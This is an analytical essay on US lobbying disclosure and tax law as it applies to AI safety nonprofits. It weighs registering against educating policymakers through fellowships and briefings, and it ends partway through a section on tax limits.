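# Whether AI safety groups should register and disclose their lobbying

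## When US law treats policy work as lobbying

AI safety groups are nonprofits that seek policies to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. Those that deal with the US government can register as lobbying organisations and publish what they spend, or they can describe their work as educating policymakers and try to avoid registering. Federal law determines how much choice they have, and it defines lobbying differently for public disclosure and for tax.

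The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA) governs disclosure and does not limit how much anyone lobbies. An organisation that passes the Act's thresholds must register with Congress and then file a public quarterly report, the LD-2, listing its lobbying expenses to the nearest $10,000, the issues and bills it worked on, its active lobbyists, and the chambers and agencies they contacted. The Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House keep the register and publish the official manual, *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), which does not have the force of law. The US Attorney for the District of Columbia enforces the Act. A knowing failure to comply can bring a civil fine of up to $200,000, and a knowing and corrupt failure can bring up to five years in prison.

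### The three-part test

An organisation that lobbies through its own staff must register when all of these are true:

1. At least one employee makes more than one lobbying contact on its behalf.
2. Lobbying activities take up at least 20% of that employee's working time for the organisation over any three-month period.
3. The organisation spends more than $16,000 on lobbying activities in a quarter, or expects to.

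A lobbying firm instead meets the money test when its income from the client exceeds $3,500 a quarter. Both thresholds took effect in January 2025, up from $14,000 and $3,000, according to Inside Political Law, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington. They are adjusted for inflation every four years.

A lobbying contact is a spoken, written or electronic communication to a covered official about one of the subjects in the Act. Those subjects are federal legislation (including proposals), regulations and executive orders, any other government policy or position, the running of federal programmes, and nominations that need Senate approval. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, committee staff, the President and everyone in the Executive Office of the President, officials at the top five levels of the executive pay scale, generals and admirals, and political appointees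 in policymaking posts. Most career civil servants, even senior ones, are not covered.

The contact condition is easy to meet. Two phone calls to two offices on the same day about the same bill make two contacts, and the second contact can also come in a later quarter. The time condition excludes far more people. The Secretary and Clerk give the example of a law firm with two lawyers working for one client. One spends 15% of her time for the client on lobbying and makes some contacts, while the other spends 25% and makes none. Neither is a lobbyist, so the firm need not register for that client however much the client pays. (Exactly 20% is enough. AFJ's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds*, a factsheet from the Alliance for Justice, which advises nonprofits on advocacy law, gives the test as "more than 20%", but the statute excludes only people who fall below that share.)

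The spending condition covers the whole organisation. Once one employee qualifies as a lobbyist, the total includes the time of every colleague who helped, a share of overhead, travel, and fees to outside lobbying firms. The organisation then must register within 45 days of the second contact or of the day it hired someone to make such contacts, whichever came first.

### Research, and the belief that education is exempt

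"Lobbying activities" is a wider term than "lobbying contacts". It also covers preparation, planning, coordination with other lobbyists, and research "intended, at the time it is performed, for use in contacts". Whether writing a paper counts therefore depends on why the author wrote it. If an analyst writes a report for publication on testing AI models, and a colleague later takes it to a meeting with Senate staff, only the meeting counts. The writing would also count if the analyst had done it for that meeting. The Secretary and Clerk treat monitoring in the same way. Tracking a bill counts if the group has future contacts in mind, but reporting back on a finished effort probably doesn't.

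It is a common belief that "education" is exempt from all this. Congress wrote 19 exceptions into the definition of a lobbying contact, which the U.S. Senate's *Definitions* reproduces in full, and none of them is for education as such. The ones most useful to a policy group cover:

- speeches, articles and other material available to the public
- testimony to a congressional committee
- comments on the record in a public proceeding
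- written answers to a covered official's request for specific information
- requests for a meeting or for the status of an action, if they include no attempt to influence the official

AFJ lists "public education activities" among the things that are not contacts, which is right as long as the education is public. A private briefing is not exempt just because it is informative. If an employee explains to committee staff how a draft AI licensing bill should be worded, that is a communication about the formulation of legislation, and it counts even if nobody asks for a vote. An educational session is most likely to fall outside the Act if it covers a general subject, such as how developers train language models, and has no connection to any bill, rule or government policy.

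Hours spent on communications that fall within an exception may still count towards the 20%. Under the official guidance, such a communication is a lobbying activity if it supports a later lobbying contact. The example given is a call to ask about the status of a bill ahead of a lobbying meeting. AFJ states in its factsheet that excepted communications do not count, so a group that relied on the factsheet alone could undercount its lobbying hours.

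### What tax law counts

Tax law defines lobbying separately because it limits how much lobbying a 501(c)(3), a charity that can receive tax-deductible gifts, may do. By default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of the charity's activities, but no number defines "substantial". The IRS weighs the time of paid staff and volunteers, the money spent, and other circumstances. A charity that lobbies too much can lose its tax exemption and owe a 5% tax on its lobbying spending for that year, and managers who knowingly agreed to the spending can owe another 5%.

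Most charities can replace this vague test with a numerical one by filing a short form to make the 501(h) election. Under the scale in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, a charity's lobbying limit is 20% of the first $500,000 it spends on charitable purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000, and 5% of the rest, up to a ceiling of $1 million. A charity that spends $5 million a year on those purposes can therefore spend $400,000 on lobbying. At most a quarter of that, $100,000, can go to grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to press legislators. The charity pays a 25% tax on any excess, and it loses its exemption if its average lobbying spending over four years exceeds 150% of its limits. Congress set the $1 million ceiling in 1976 and has not raised it.

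The tax definition of lobbying that applies to these charities is much more permissive toward research. According to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule C (Form 990)* (2025), a communication with a legislator is direct lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. Specific legislation means a bill already before a legislature, or a specific proposal that the group supports or opposes. Nonpartisan analysis is exempt even if it takes a side, provided it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusion. Pressing an agency over a regulation is generally not lobbying. However, the tax definition includes state, local and grassroots lobbying, which the LDA leaves out.

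| Activity | LDA | Tax definition for a 501(h) charity |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a senator in private to back a bill | Counts | Counts |
| Giving committee staff an unpublished, full and fair analysis of a bill | Counts | Exempt, even if it takes a side |
| Meeting a White House official about an executive order | Counts | Does not count |
| Answering in writing a Senate aide's spoken request for specific facts about a bill | Exempt | Counts if it takes a side, unless it is nonpartisan analysis |
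| Urging the public to write to Congress about a bill | Does not count | Counts |
| Lobbying a state legislator on a state bill | Does not count | Counts |

The second row probably explains much of the belief about education. That belief is roughly true in tax law, but people also apply it to a statute where it is false.

### Which definition a charity may use

An organisation reporting its own lobbying expenses on the LD-2 chooses one of three accounting methods, which use either the LDA's definitions or the tax code's. Method A uses the LDA's definitions. Method B is for charities that report lobbying under section 6033(b)(8) of the tax code. Method C is for businesses, trade associations and some other non-charities, which calculate their non-deductible lobbying costs under section 162(e). A filer that chooses B or C enters the figure it would report to the IRS and must keep using that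 method for the calendar year.

Paragraph (b)(8) of the U.S. Code's *Returns by exempt organizations* limits Method B to charities with a 501(h) election in effect, although the official guidance describes the method as if it were open to 501(c)(3) organisations in general. A charity that has stayed with the "substantial part" test must therefore use the LDA's own definitions, and AFJ reads the law the same way.

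The U.S. Code's *Estimates based on tax reporting system* (section 1610 of Title 2) limits how far an electing charity can use the tax definitions. The charity may use the tax definition for money, both to check its spending against the $16,000 threshold and to report its expenses. For everything else, including who is a lobbyist and whose hours count, it must use the LDA definition for Congress and may use the tax definition only for the executive branch. A private briefing to Senate staff about a bill is therefore still a lobbying contact, even if it is balanced, and the hours spent on it count towards the 20% threshold.

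But the cost of that briefing may not count toward the dollar total. A charity must register only if all three conditions hold, so it can employ people who are plainly lobbyists under the Act and still not have to register if its spending under the tax definition is below $16,000. A 1998 amendment supports this reading, because it extended the section from a "registrant" to any eligible "person". The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, found in *Federal Lobbying* (1999) that an organisation over the threshold on the LDA definition might get under it by using the tax one, and that the tax definitions could mean less disclosure. GAO suggested that Congress either abolish the option or limit it to federal lobbying expenses. GAO recorded that Congress had done neither by June 2005, and the option is still in the Code.

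A filer using Method B, which applies the tax definition of lobbying, cannot subtract state or grassroots lobbying from its total. Choosing this method could therefore push a group campaigning for a state AI bill over the registration threshold. Most organisations that had the choice in GAO's study reported under the LDA definition.

### 501(c)(4) groups and foundation money

A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, may lobby without a set limit in pursuit of its purpose, but donors generally cannot deduct their gifts. If it lobbies, it also becomes ineligible for federal grants, awards and loans. The same LDA thresholds apply to it as to a charity.

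Private foundations, which fund much nonprofit work, face the tightest rules. Lobbying is a "taxable expenditure" for them, and *Understanding the Limits on Lobbying by Grantmakers*, a note by the law firm Robinson Bradshaw, puts the initial tax at 20% of the amount, plus 5% on the managers. A foundation can still support a charity that lobbies. According to the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, a grant for general support is usually safe if the foundation does not earmark it for lobbying, even if the charity later spends the money on lobbying. Grants to a 501(c)(4) require the foundation to exercise "expenditure responsibility". Under the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)*, this means the foundation must make all reasonable efforts to see that the grantee spends the money only on the stated purpose, collect full reports from the grantee, and report in detail to the IRS.

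Foundations can give to charities more easily than to other groups, so a group that depends on foundation money has good reason to be a charity and to watch its lobbying limit. That limit is the same whether or not the charity registers under the LDA. AFJ points out that registering does not affect a group's tax status.

### A worked example

At a hypothetical charity, full-time employees work 520 hours a quarter (13 weeks of 40 hours), so the 20% threshold is 104 hours. One policy employee costs the charity $45,000 a quarter and spends 130 hours, or 25% of her time, meeting congressional staff and preparing for those meetings, which makes her a lobbyist under the Act. Her lobbying costs only $11,250, so the charity need not register if it has no other lobbying expenses. A second employee with the same cost and hours would bring the total to $22,500, and the charity would have to register.

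Inside Political Law plays down the spending test, on the ground that the pay of anyone who qualifies as a lobbyist "will almost always cross these thresholds", though it allows that some smaller organisations and nonprofits may be exceptions. At $45,000 a quarter, an employee would have to lobby for about 36% of her time to cross the threshold alone. For a small safety group the exception could easily be the normal case. (Other costs count too: just over $4,750 of a director's time or a consultant's fees would have tipped the one-lobbyist charity over.)

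If five such employees instead each lobby for 15% of their time, or 78 hours, the charity spends $33,750 a quarter on lobbying, more than twice the threshold. But none of them reaches 104 hours, so the charity has no lobbyist and no duty to register. The accounting method can also matter. Suppose the charity has the two employees at 25% and has made the 501(h) election, and half of their lobbying time goes into full and fair analyses of bills, which they give to committee staff. Its lobbying spending is $22,500 under Method A and $11,250 under Method B, so it stays under the threshold by choosing Method B. If it also spends $6,000 on a campaign for a state bill, its Method B total rises to $17,250 and it has to register.

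### Where the law leaves a choice

A group must register if it meets all three conditions and no permitted accounting method puts its spending below the threshold. This requirement doesn't depend on whether the group calls its work education or whether disclosure is good strategy.

A group below the thresholds can register voluntarily. The official guidance allows for filings that the law does not require, such as one for a client that pays nothing, and applies the same rules to them. The group must then report every quarter until it terminates the registration, marking a "no activity" box if it did no lobbying. Each lobbyist it lists must also file a report on political contributions twice a year, even if the group listed that person only out of caution.

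A group can also arrange its work to stay below the thresholds. It can keep each employee's lobbying under 20% of their time, publish its analysis instead of delivering it in private, wait for officials to ask for specific information and answer in writing, or use the tax definitions if it qualifies. AFJ presents the tax option to nonprofits as ordinary planning and notes that it could determine whether an organisation has to register. The group has to actually work this way, since the test depends on what employees do and intend. The law leaves each safety group to decide whether it should make such arrangements, or should register when it has no duty to.

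## The case for registering openly

Safety groups began registering lobbyists fairly late. In *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* (2024), Brendan Bordelon of Politico described a movement that had tried to influence Washington mainly through think tanks and congressional fellowships. Then two nonprofits, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) and the Center for AI Safety, registered their first lobbyists in late 2023. Each spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of that year.

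The second group is registered as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a social welfare organisation whose registration took effect on 11 September 2023. Louise Matsakis (2023) had noticed the filing by October, in Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*. CAIP's registration took effect on 20 November. Two of its staff, Jason Green-Lowe and Jakub Kraus, also registered as individuals with CAIP as their client. Their registrations took effect in July and August, so they cover lobbying going back to the summer.

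The former congressman Brad Carson and the entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend launched Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in March 2024, and it registered that month, too late for Bordelon's article. In April, Caitlin Oprysko (2024) reported in the Politico newsletter *Rail lobby hires Davis* that ARI had registered an in-house lobbyist, Douglass Calidas, and had hired two outside firms, but she gave no figure for its spending. Three more groups concerned with advanced AI registered in 2025: Encode in March, the AI Policy Network in April and the Alliance for Secure AI Action in October.

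CAIP and the Action Fund chose to work this way, but once they did, they probably had to register, because close to $100,000 a quarter was about seven times the spending threshold of the time. The case for registering is therefore mostly a case for lobbying in plain view. It consists of several arguments, and some may hold even if others fail.

### Who is paid to change the law

The accountability argument is that people who will live under a law should be able to find out who was paid to shape it, even if the lobbyists are doing nothing wrong. A safety group may be entirely right about AI, but it is still a private organisation using private money to ask the government to restrict what other people do.

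ARI's report for the third quarter of 2024 shows what the public learns from registration (U.S. Senate, 2024). It listed two lobbyists and their earlier government jobs. Calidas had been chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar and chief counsel to Senator Joe Manchin, and Satya Thallam had worked in the White House budget office and as chief economist of a Senate committee. ARI reported $230,000 in expenses, contacts with both chambers, and lobbying on the 2025 spending bills for the Commerce and Justice departments. A rival, a reporter or a voter can look this up without ARI's cooperation and see which former aides now bring ARI's requests to their old colleagues.

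Such filings also let researchers measure AI lobbying as a whole. The consumer group Public Citizen, in *Generative Influence*, used lobbying disclosures to count 3,570 people who lobbied on AI in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists. That count omits people who do similar work without registering.

How much a reader can learn from a filing depends heavily on who wrote it. ARI entered the same sentence for its other two issue areas: "Issues related to the responsible governance of artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies." ProPublica's *Lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation* shows that ARI had also used those words in its registration. A reader could not tell from them whether ARI wanted stricter or looser rules. Kraus was more specific. According to ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc*, he registered to support legislation that "mitigates catastrophic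 risks from advanced, general-purpose artificial intelligence", and he named a bill in his filings, the AI Labeling Act of 2023.

Registration also provides less disclosure than the premise calls for. People who ask who is behind a lobbying campaign usually want to know where the money comes from. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) registered and was open about its lobbying and aims, but it kept most of its funding sources private. It explained on its website that it was funded mainly by individuals, several of whom had grown rich in the dot-com boom or at hedge funds, and that it withheld their names to protect their privacy. It did disclose seed funding through an organisation sponsored by Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and a policy of refusing money from companies that build AI software or hardware.

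### The standard safety groups set for companies

Safety groups routinely ask AI companies to disclose more than the companies would like. The consistency argument is that the groups should accept the same kind of scrutiny themselves.

CAIP is a good test because its demands were specific. It wanted a law under which private auditors would examine the most advanced AI models and a government office could block a model after an inadequate audit. It also wanted wholesalers to report sales of 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter. One of its reasons was that voluntary arrangements leave too much to the company, because an outside evaluator with no legal backing has to accept whatever access the developer offers. An organisation that reasons this way is badly placed to argue that the public should rely only on its own description of its work, whether as education or anything else.

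The parallel isn't exact. CAIP wanted audits because it believed an advanced model could escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon, and a nonprofit's meetings with Senate staff pose no such danger. A group could consistently support inspecting dangerous products but not small advocacy organisations.

The argument for registering is much harder to reject when a safety group is writing about lobbying itself. In *AI’s Lobbying Surge and Public Safety*, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) used OpenAI's disclosures to show that the company's lobbying spending had roughly tripled in a year, and used Microsoft's to add up its spending. CAIP accepted that companies have legitimate interests to defend, but objected that they were using their money to fight every mandatory safeguard. It could make this criticism only because both companies had filed reports. A safety group that relies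 on such reports while arranging to avoid filing its own is asking for a rule that binds only its opponents.

### Asking for a particular bill

The third argument is practical. A group that is trying to stay off the register has to ration its lobbying hours and watch what it says in private to officials. A group that has registered can tell a congressional office which bill it wants and how to word it, and can keep doing so. (CAIP had no tax limit on its lobbying either, but it owed that to being a 501(c)(4), not to registering.)

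CAIP built its whole strategy on asking policymakers for specific legislation. *Introducing the Center for AI Policy* (2023), its launch announcement, contrasted it with organisations that were developing ideas and gathering influence to use later. CAIP would draft legislation and push for it immediately, and would tell policymakers it was doing so because of the risk of human extinction. In a May 2025 appeal for donations, Jason Green-Lowe, by then its executive director, described its mission as "to directly and openly urge the US Congress to pass strong AI safety legislation." He argued that if a group makes no definite request, a congressional office probably won't work out what it wants.

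Green-Lowe reports that CAIP held 406 congressional meetings in under two years. It published a complete model bill in April 2024 and revised it in April 2025 to appeal more to Republicans, relying more on private auditors and less on bureaucracy. Three congressional offices accepted its edits to their draft bills, including changes to strengthen a safety office and to protect the financial independence of safety officials. CAIP endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsoring offices quoted it in their press releases. It was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a $5 million measure to help laboratories that sell synthetic DNA check who their customers are. Several offices also invited it to propose AI safety measures for the annual defence and spending bills, and it submitted fifteen.

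A group that gave only general briefings could have done very little of this. Editing a draft bill for a congressional office is about as clear a case of lobbying as the Act contains. At half an hour each, 406 meetings take only about 200 hours, but CAIP had two lobbyists covering all of Congress, and Green-Lowe thought they needed policy experts, organisers and a communications director to support them. That supporting work also counts towards the thresholds, so a group working this way could hardly stay below them for long.

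It is less clear whether the freedom produced better policy. None of the three edited bills passed, which Green-Lowe attributed to an unusually unproductive Congress. He also declined to name the three offices, because doing so would have breached Washington norms. That makes the claim hard to check, and the public still can't trace the most consequential lobbying CAIP described. Tristan Williams, who worked on CAIP's policy team, wrote after it closed that its impact was basically unknown, although he thought it had been building relationships that would have been useful later. The record shows that offices will work with a small registered group that openly asks for strict rules, but it can't show that they would have listened less to the same people if they had asked for less.

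### Disclosure before exposure

The last argument is about reputation. Reporters are likely to find out that wealthy donors are paying to influence AI policy, whether or not anyone files a form. A story about secret lobbying would hurt a group more than a story about lobbying it had already disclosed. A group should therefore disclose early, when it can still describe its work in its own words.

An example of the worse story appeared just before the first registrations became news. In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, about fellowships that placed AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker financed largely by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, funded the fellowships. Sage Lazzaro (2023), summarising the report in a Fortune newsletter, wrote that Open Philanthropy was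 "covertly wielding influence across Washington". It would be hard to describe a group that way if it had filed a report on its lobbying. When Bordelon wrote about CAIP and the Action Fund four months later, he described them as "directly lobbying".

But his article wasn't friendly. The headline called them "doomsayers funded by billionaires", and the opening sentence repeated critics' view that their work was a smokescreen to head off regulation and competition. Those critics argued that the groups' proposals would keep smaller companies out of the market and distract from present harms such as job losses and discrimination. The registrations made the story newsworthy and supplied its spending figures. So disclosure brought the groups bad press and did not free them from suspicion. The argument requires only that disclosure do less harm than exposure, but two articles about different activities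 are weak evidence for that.

Green-Lowe claimed that the press had once portrayed AI safety advocacy as "a naive or corrupt pet project sponsored by billionaires", but by 2025 was treating advocates as heroes and discussing their proposals instead of their funders. This is CAIP's own assessment, made while asking for money, and he offered no systematic comparison of the coverage. He attributed the change to CAIP's steady work with journalists, not to registration. CAIP gave them facts and introductions even for stories that wouldn't quote it.

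A reader of Williams's draft suggested another explanation, which Williams found fairly convincing. Safety groups had at first looked like the dominant force in AI policy, and as it became obvious that industry was winning, critical reporters turned to industry. Politico's later story *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* fits this explanation well. It covered a campaign led by IBM and Meta that also involved Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch. If reporters' shift to industry is the main reason coverage became friendlier, it would have done so even if CAIP had not registered.

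In any case, the improvement was partial. In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of the technology on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of billionaires from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charitable money where it does the most good. Fortune (2025) reported that he put the scale of the alleged plot at $1 billion. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* took a similar view of the Secure AI Project, which works with state legislators, noting that its leader had spent seven years at Open Philanthropy and that the group didn't disclose its donors.

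These attacks focus on funding, while a lobbying report mainly shows who lobbies. To blunt them, a group would also have to publish its donors' names, which CAIP had decided against. Even that might not help much, since Open Philanthropy's role was already public and critics still used it in their attacks.

### Why the Center for AI Policy ran out of money

CAIP's closure in 2025 could discourage other groups from copying it. It began in June 2023 with four volunteers with no political experience, and reached its full staff of ten only in January 2025. Green-Lowe recalled that several donors wrote six-figure cheques in 2024 after half an hour on Zoom, but in 2025 the group's funding fell by more than half. By May it had about $150,000 in the bank and needed $133,000 a month. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund were among the funders that had turned it down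 or not replied. Green-Lowe said that none of them gave him specific criticisms, and that they had better options, had stopped believing in politics as a route to AI safety, or had heard from others that CAIP was a poor bet.

Williams blamed both the group and its funders. CAIP had hired too fast, he wrote, which left people in jobs that didn't suit them and gaps in important skills, including technical ones. Staff disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early. Williams had first thought that funders broadly opposed advocacy. People who knew the funding world persuaded him that CAIP's failings had mattered more than he had believed, and that most funders would support advocacy but set a very high bar for it. Funders worried that clumsy lobbying could make AI safety a partisan issue or lock in a bad law. Williams thought the bar was too high, and gave a very rough estimate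 that less than 3% of AI safety funding went to direct advocacy.

Williams had an obvious motive to blame the funders, so his admissions about CAIP deserve more weight than his complaints. Hardly anything on his list has to do with registration. Bad hiring would have hurt an unregistered group just as much. The worry about partisanship and bad laws applies equally to anyone who lobbies Congress for ambitious legislation, whether or not they file reports. CAIP's 501(c)(4) status probably reduced its donations, but a group can register without taking that status.

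Registering might have hurt CAIP indirectly, by prompting press coverage that frightened donors away. A government relations professional who commented on Green-Lowe's appeal suggested that coverage, including Politico's, had tied safety groups to their funders and so made it riskier for prominent donors to support federal policy work. The commenter didn't know whether this had influenced any of CAIP's funders, and the funders didn't mention it among the reasons they gave Green-Lowe. The timing also fits the theory poorly, since Bordelon's article appeared in February 2024 and CAIP found money easy to raise that year. Politico had also criticized the fellowships, which involved no registration.

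ARI is the most useful comparison. It registered within months of CAIP, hired more outside lobbyists and put its name to more moderate bills. According to Williams, it received large grants from Open Philanthropy for both its social welfare and its charitable work. It was still operating in August 2026, when Carson helped lead a call for a federal investigation of OpenAI, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *In the News*. One group's survival doesn't prove that registration is harmless, but the grants show that a major safety funder was willing to pay for registered lobbying. Registration probably wasn't what put funders off CAIP.

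## The case for educating policymakers without registering

Direct lobbying is the smaller part of AI safety work in Washington. In 2025 Green-Lowe used the websites of organisations that favour some kind of AI governance to count about 200 full-time researchers on US policy and 56 advocates. He was arguing for more advocates, and he sorted people largely by job title. Most of the effort goes into informing officials. Funders pay for fellows to work inside congressional offices and agencies, think tanks publish research and brief officials on it, and universities and nonprofits invite officials to private briefings and events.

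### Politico's investigation of the Horizon fellowship

The best-known account of this route is Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It focused mainly on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) effectively created in 2022. Horizon trains people with technical backgrounds for about ten weeks, helps them find a host office, and pays them for a year or two. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group.

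Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the work on AI legislation under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licensing for advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Politico also found current or former fellows at the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and several think tanks. Two of those think tanks also had grants from Open Philanthropy. RAND received $15.5 million in spring 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had received $97 million since its founding.

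Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not draft bills or brief lawmakers on subjects in which their backers have a stake. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide the source of the money. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, objected to the ideas themselves. She expected a focus on speculative catastrophes to draw attention away from present harms such as bias and lost privacy, and thought licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply.

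Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that the organisation had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows, and that it funded many people who did not share its worries about catastrophe. He also argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic more than their smaller rivals. Moskovitz said any profit from Anthropic would go to philanthropy. Horizon's executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", did not select for belief in long-term AI risk, and did not direct fellows to particular offices.

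The denial about selection needs a small qualification, because Open Philanthropy wrote in a 2022 document that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it expected no particular worldview. The claim of independence is harder to assess. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot said that Horizon raised money from a range of donors and refused any who wanted to influence specific policy outcomes. But Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. That is more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit. Horizon clearly depended on its main funder,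 even if it takes no instructions from it.

Neither article shows a fellow changing a bill at a funder's request. The Washington Examiner came closest, reporting that Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill giving American buyers priority for advanced chips, a cause many effective altruists support. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on it. By then Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and some fellows had published essays against heavy regulation of AI.

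### Rules for fellows with outside funding

A fellow advises a senator as a member of the senator's staff, so the advice is probably not a lobbying contact under the LDA unless the fellow is speaking on someone else's behalf. Ethics rules govern fellowships instead. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, to which Politico traced the arrangement, covers only the agency placements. Its definition of a federal agency, reproduced by GovInfo, names executive agencies and bodies such as the Library of Congress, but not members' offices or committees.

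The House and Senate both allow outside-funded fellowships that exist mainly to educate the fellow. A Senate fellow funded mainly by one company, individual or industry may not work on issues related to that funder's interests. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts* also states this rule more broadly, applying it to any outside entity that funds the programme. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) bars duties that would benefit the sponsor, directly or indirectly, other than by broadening the fellow's knowledge. POGO thinks this effectively stops groups from using fellowships to lobby indirectly.

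It is unclear how these rules apply to Horizon. If a foundation's concern about AI risk is an "interest", and if the rules cover Horizon's largest donor as well as Horizon itself, many AI fellows were working on forbidden subjects. If the rules cover only Horizon, and Horizon has no policy positions, there is hardly any conflict. The House manual's example is a much easier case, in which a scientist's employer, a drug company, would profit from a bill.

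The public can't check much of this either. A senator who hosts a fellow paid from outside the Senate must file a public report of the fellow's pay and its source. But the form, the Senate Ethics Committee's *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025), has no space for the issues the fellow works on. POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* examined 442 reports filed between April 2016 and July 2018 and found that about 14% omitted the source of income. Fellowship programmes did not have to name their own donors, and the House required no such reports.

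Federal conflict-of-interest law applies to people on loan to agencies from outside organisations. *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Summary*, a memo from the director of the Office of Government Ethics (Cusick, 2006), explained that they may not take part in matters affecting their home institution's finances without a waiver, although that institution may pay their salary. Because the law concerns financial interests, it would not stop a fellow from working on AI rules that a donor wants for other reasons.

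### The shortage of technical staff

Zwetsloot defends the fellowship on the grounds that government lacks people who understand the technology. He told Politico that offices need their own experts "to not be overpowered by corporate lobbying", and that he hoped fellowships like his would one day be unnecessary. This is the best argument for the informal route, and even critics of fellowships accept much of it. POGO reported that House offices lost 3,040 staff positions between 1979 and 2015, and it sponsored two congressional fellows of its own. Horizon isn't unusual in offering such a fellowship. The programme described in TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* placed 15 technologists in Congress in 2026.

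Unlike a lobbyist, a fellow can also help an office judge what all the lobbyists are telling it. The main weakness is that whoever pays for the experts can influence which expertise Congress gets, even without instructing them. If one donor pays for most of the AI fellows, an office may hear a lot about engineered pathogens and little about biased hiring software.

The argument also supports only the placement of experts under the direction of a public office, which doesn't require registration under the LDA. It doesn't show that a group's own employees should brief congressional staff without registering, because they could give the same briefing after the group had filed.

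### Both sides call it education

Defenders also say that much of this work is not advocacy for any particular law. Zwetsloot says Horizon takes no policy positions. A spokesperson for the Center for a New American Security, another think tank with Open Philanthropy grants, said the same of her institution.

But registered lobbyists also describe their work as education. *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, a September 2024 Associated Press report carried by ABC News, quotes Craig Albright, the top lobbyist at the Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM. Albright said lawmakers wanted to be educated and called educating them "the primary thing that we do." Varun Krovi, who ran government relations for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, praised educational campaigns because "you are not asking them to support X bill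 or oppose Y bill". The Action Fund had been on the federal lobbying register for a year by then.

So a group can register and still educate, and the word "educate" does not distinguish safety groups from companies. Krovi's explanation also gives reason to doubt that a briefing without a request is neutral. He called the approach "incredibly powerful" because it builds trust with members and their staff, and a group can use that trust later when it does have a request.

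A better way to tell research from persuasion is to ask whether the conclusion could have come out differently, and whether outsiders can read the work and respond to it. MIT is a fairly clear example of independent expertise. Its researchers study AI, and it has held briefings for lawmakers in Boston and Washington. MIT also has interests of its own. One of its department heads told the Associated Press that academics need more computing power. A private request for Congress to fund it would be lobbying. The Software Alliance is a clear example of persuasion. According to the Associated Press, most AI industry lobbyists mainly aimed to convince Washington that fears about AI are overblown and that it should not copy the European Union's rules. Albright's slides may be accurate, but companies with a stake in the outcome pay for them.

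The hard case is a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI that Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, emailed to members of a network of policy groups in April 2023. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, that it was "not a RAND report", and that recipients should keep it "off the public internet." A RAND spokesperson told Politico that Alstott wanted it kept private because it wasn't final. Alstott was an expert drawing on his own field, and scholars often circulate drafts, but he was privately sharing a proposal for a law with congressional staff.

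Whether it was legally lobbying depends on facts Politico didn't report, such as whether Alstott was acting for RAND or for himself. Even if he was acting for RAND, RAND would have had to register only if the work also passed the tests for time and spending. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, recommended licensing in testimony to a House committee and in the Washington Post. The LDA exempts both. The important difference is that anyone who disagreed with Matheny could read his proposal.

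### Tax limits and the lobbyist label

There are two other plausible arguments that Horizon, Open Philanthropy and the think tanks did not make in the replies quoted above. One is that charities must limit their lobbying and private foundations may not earmark grants for it. This is a good reason for a charity to do more research than lobbying, but not to stay off the register, because registering does not change the limit.

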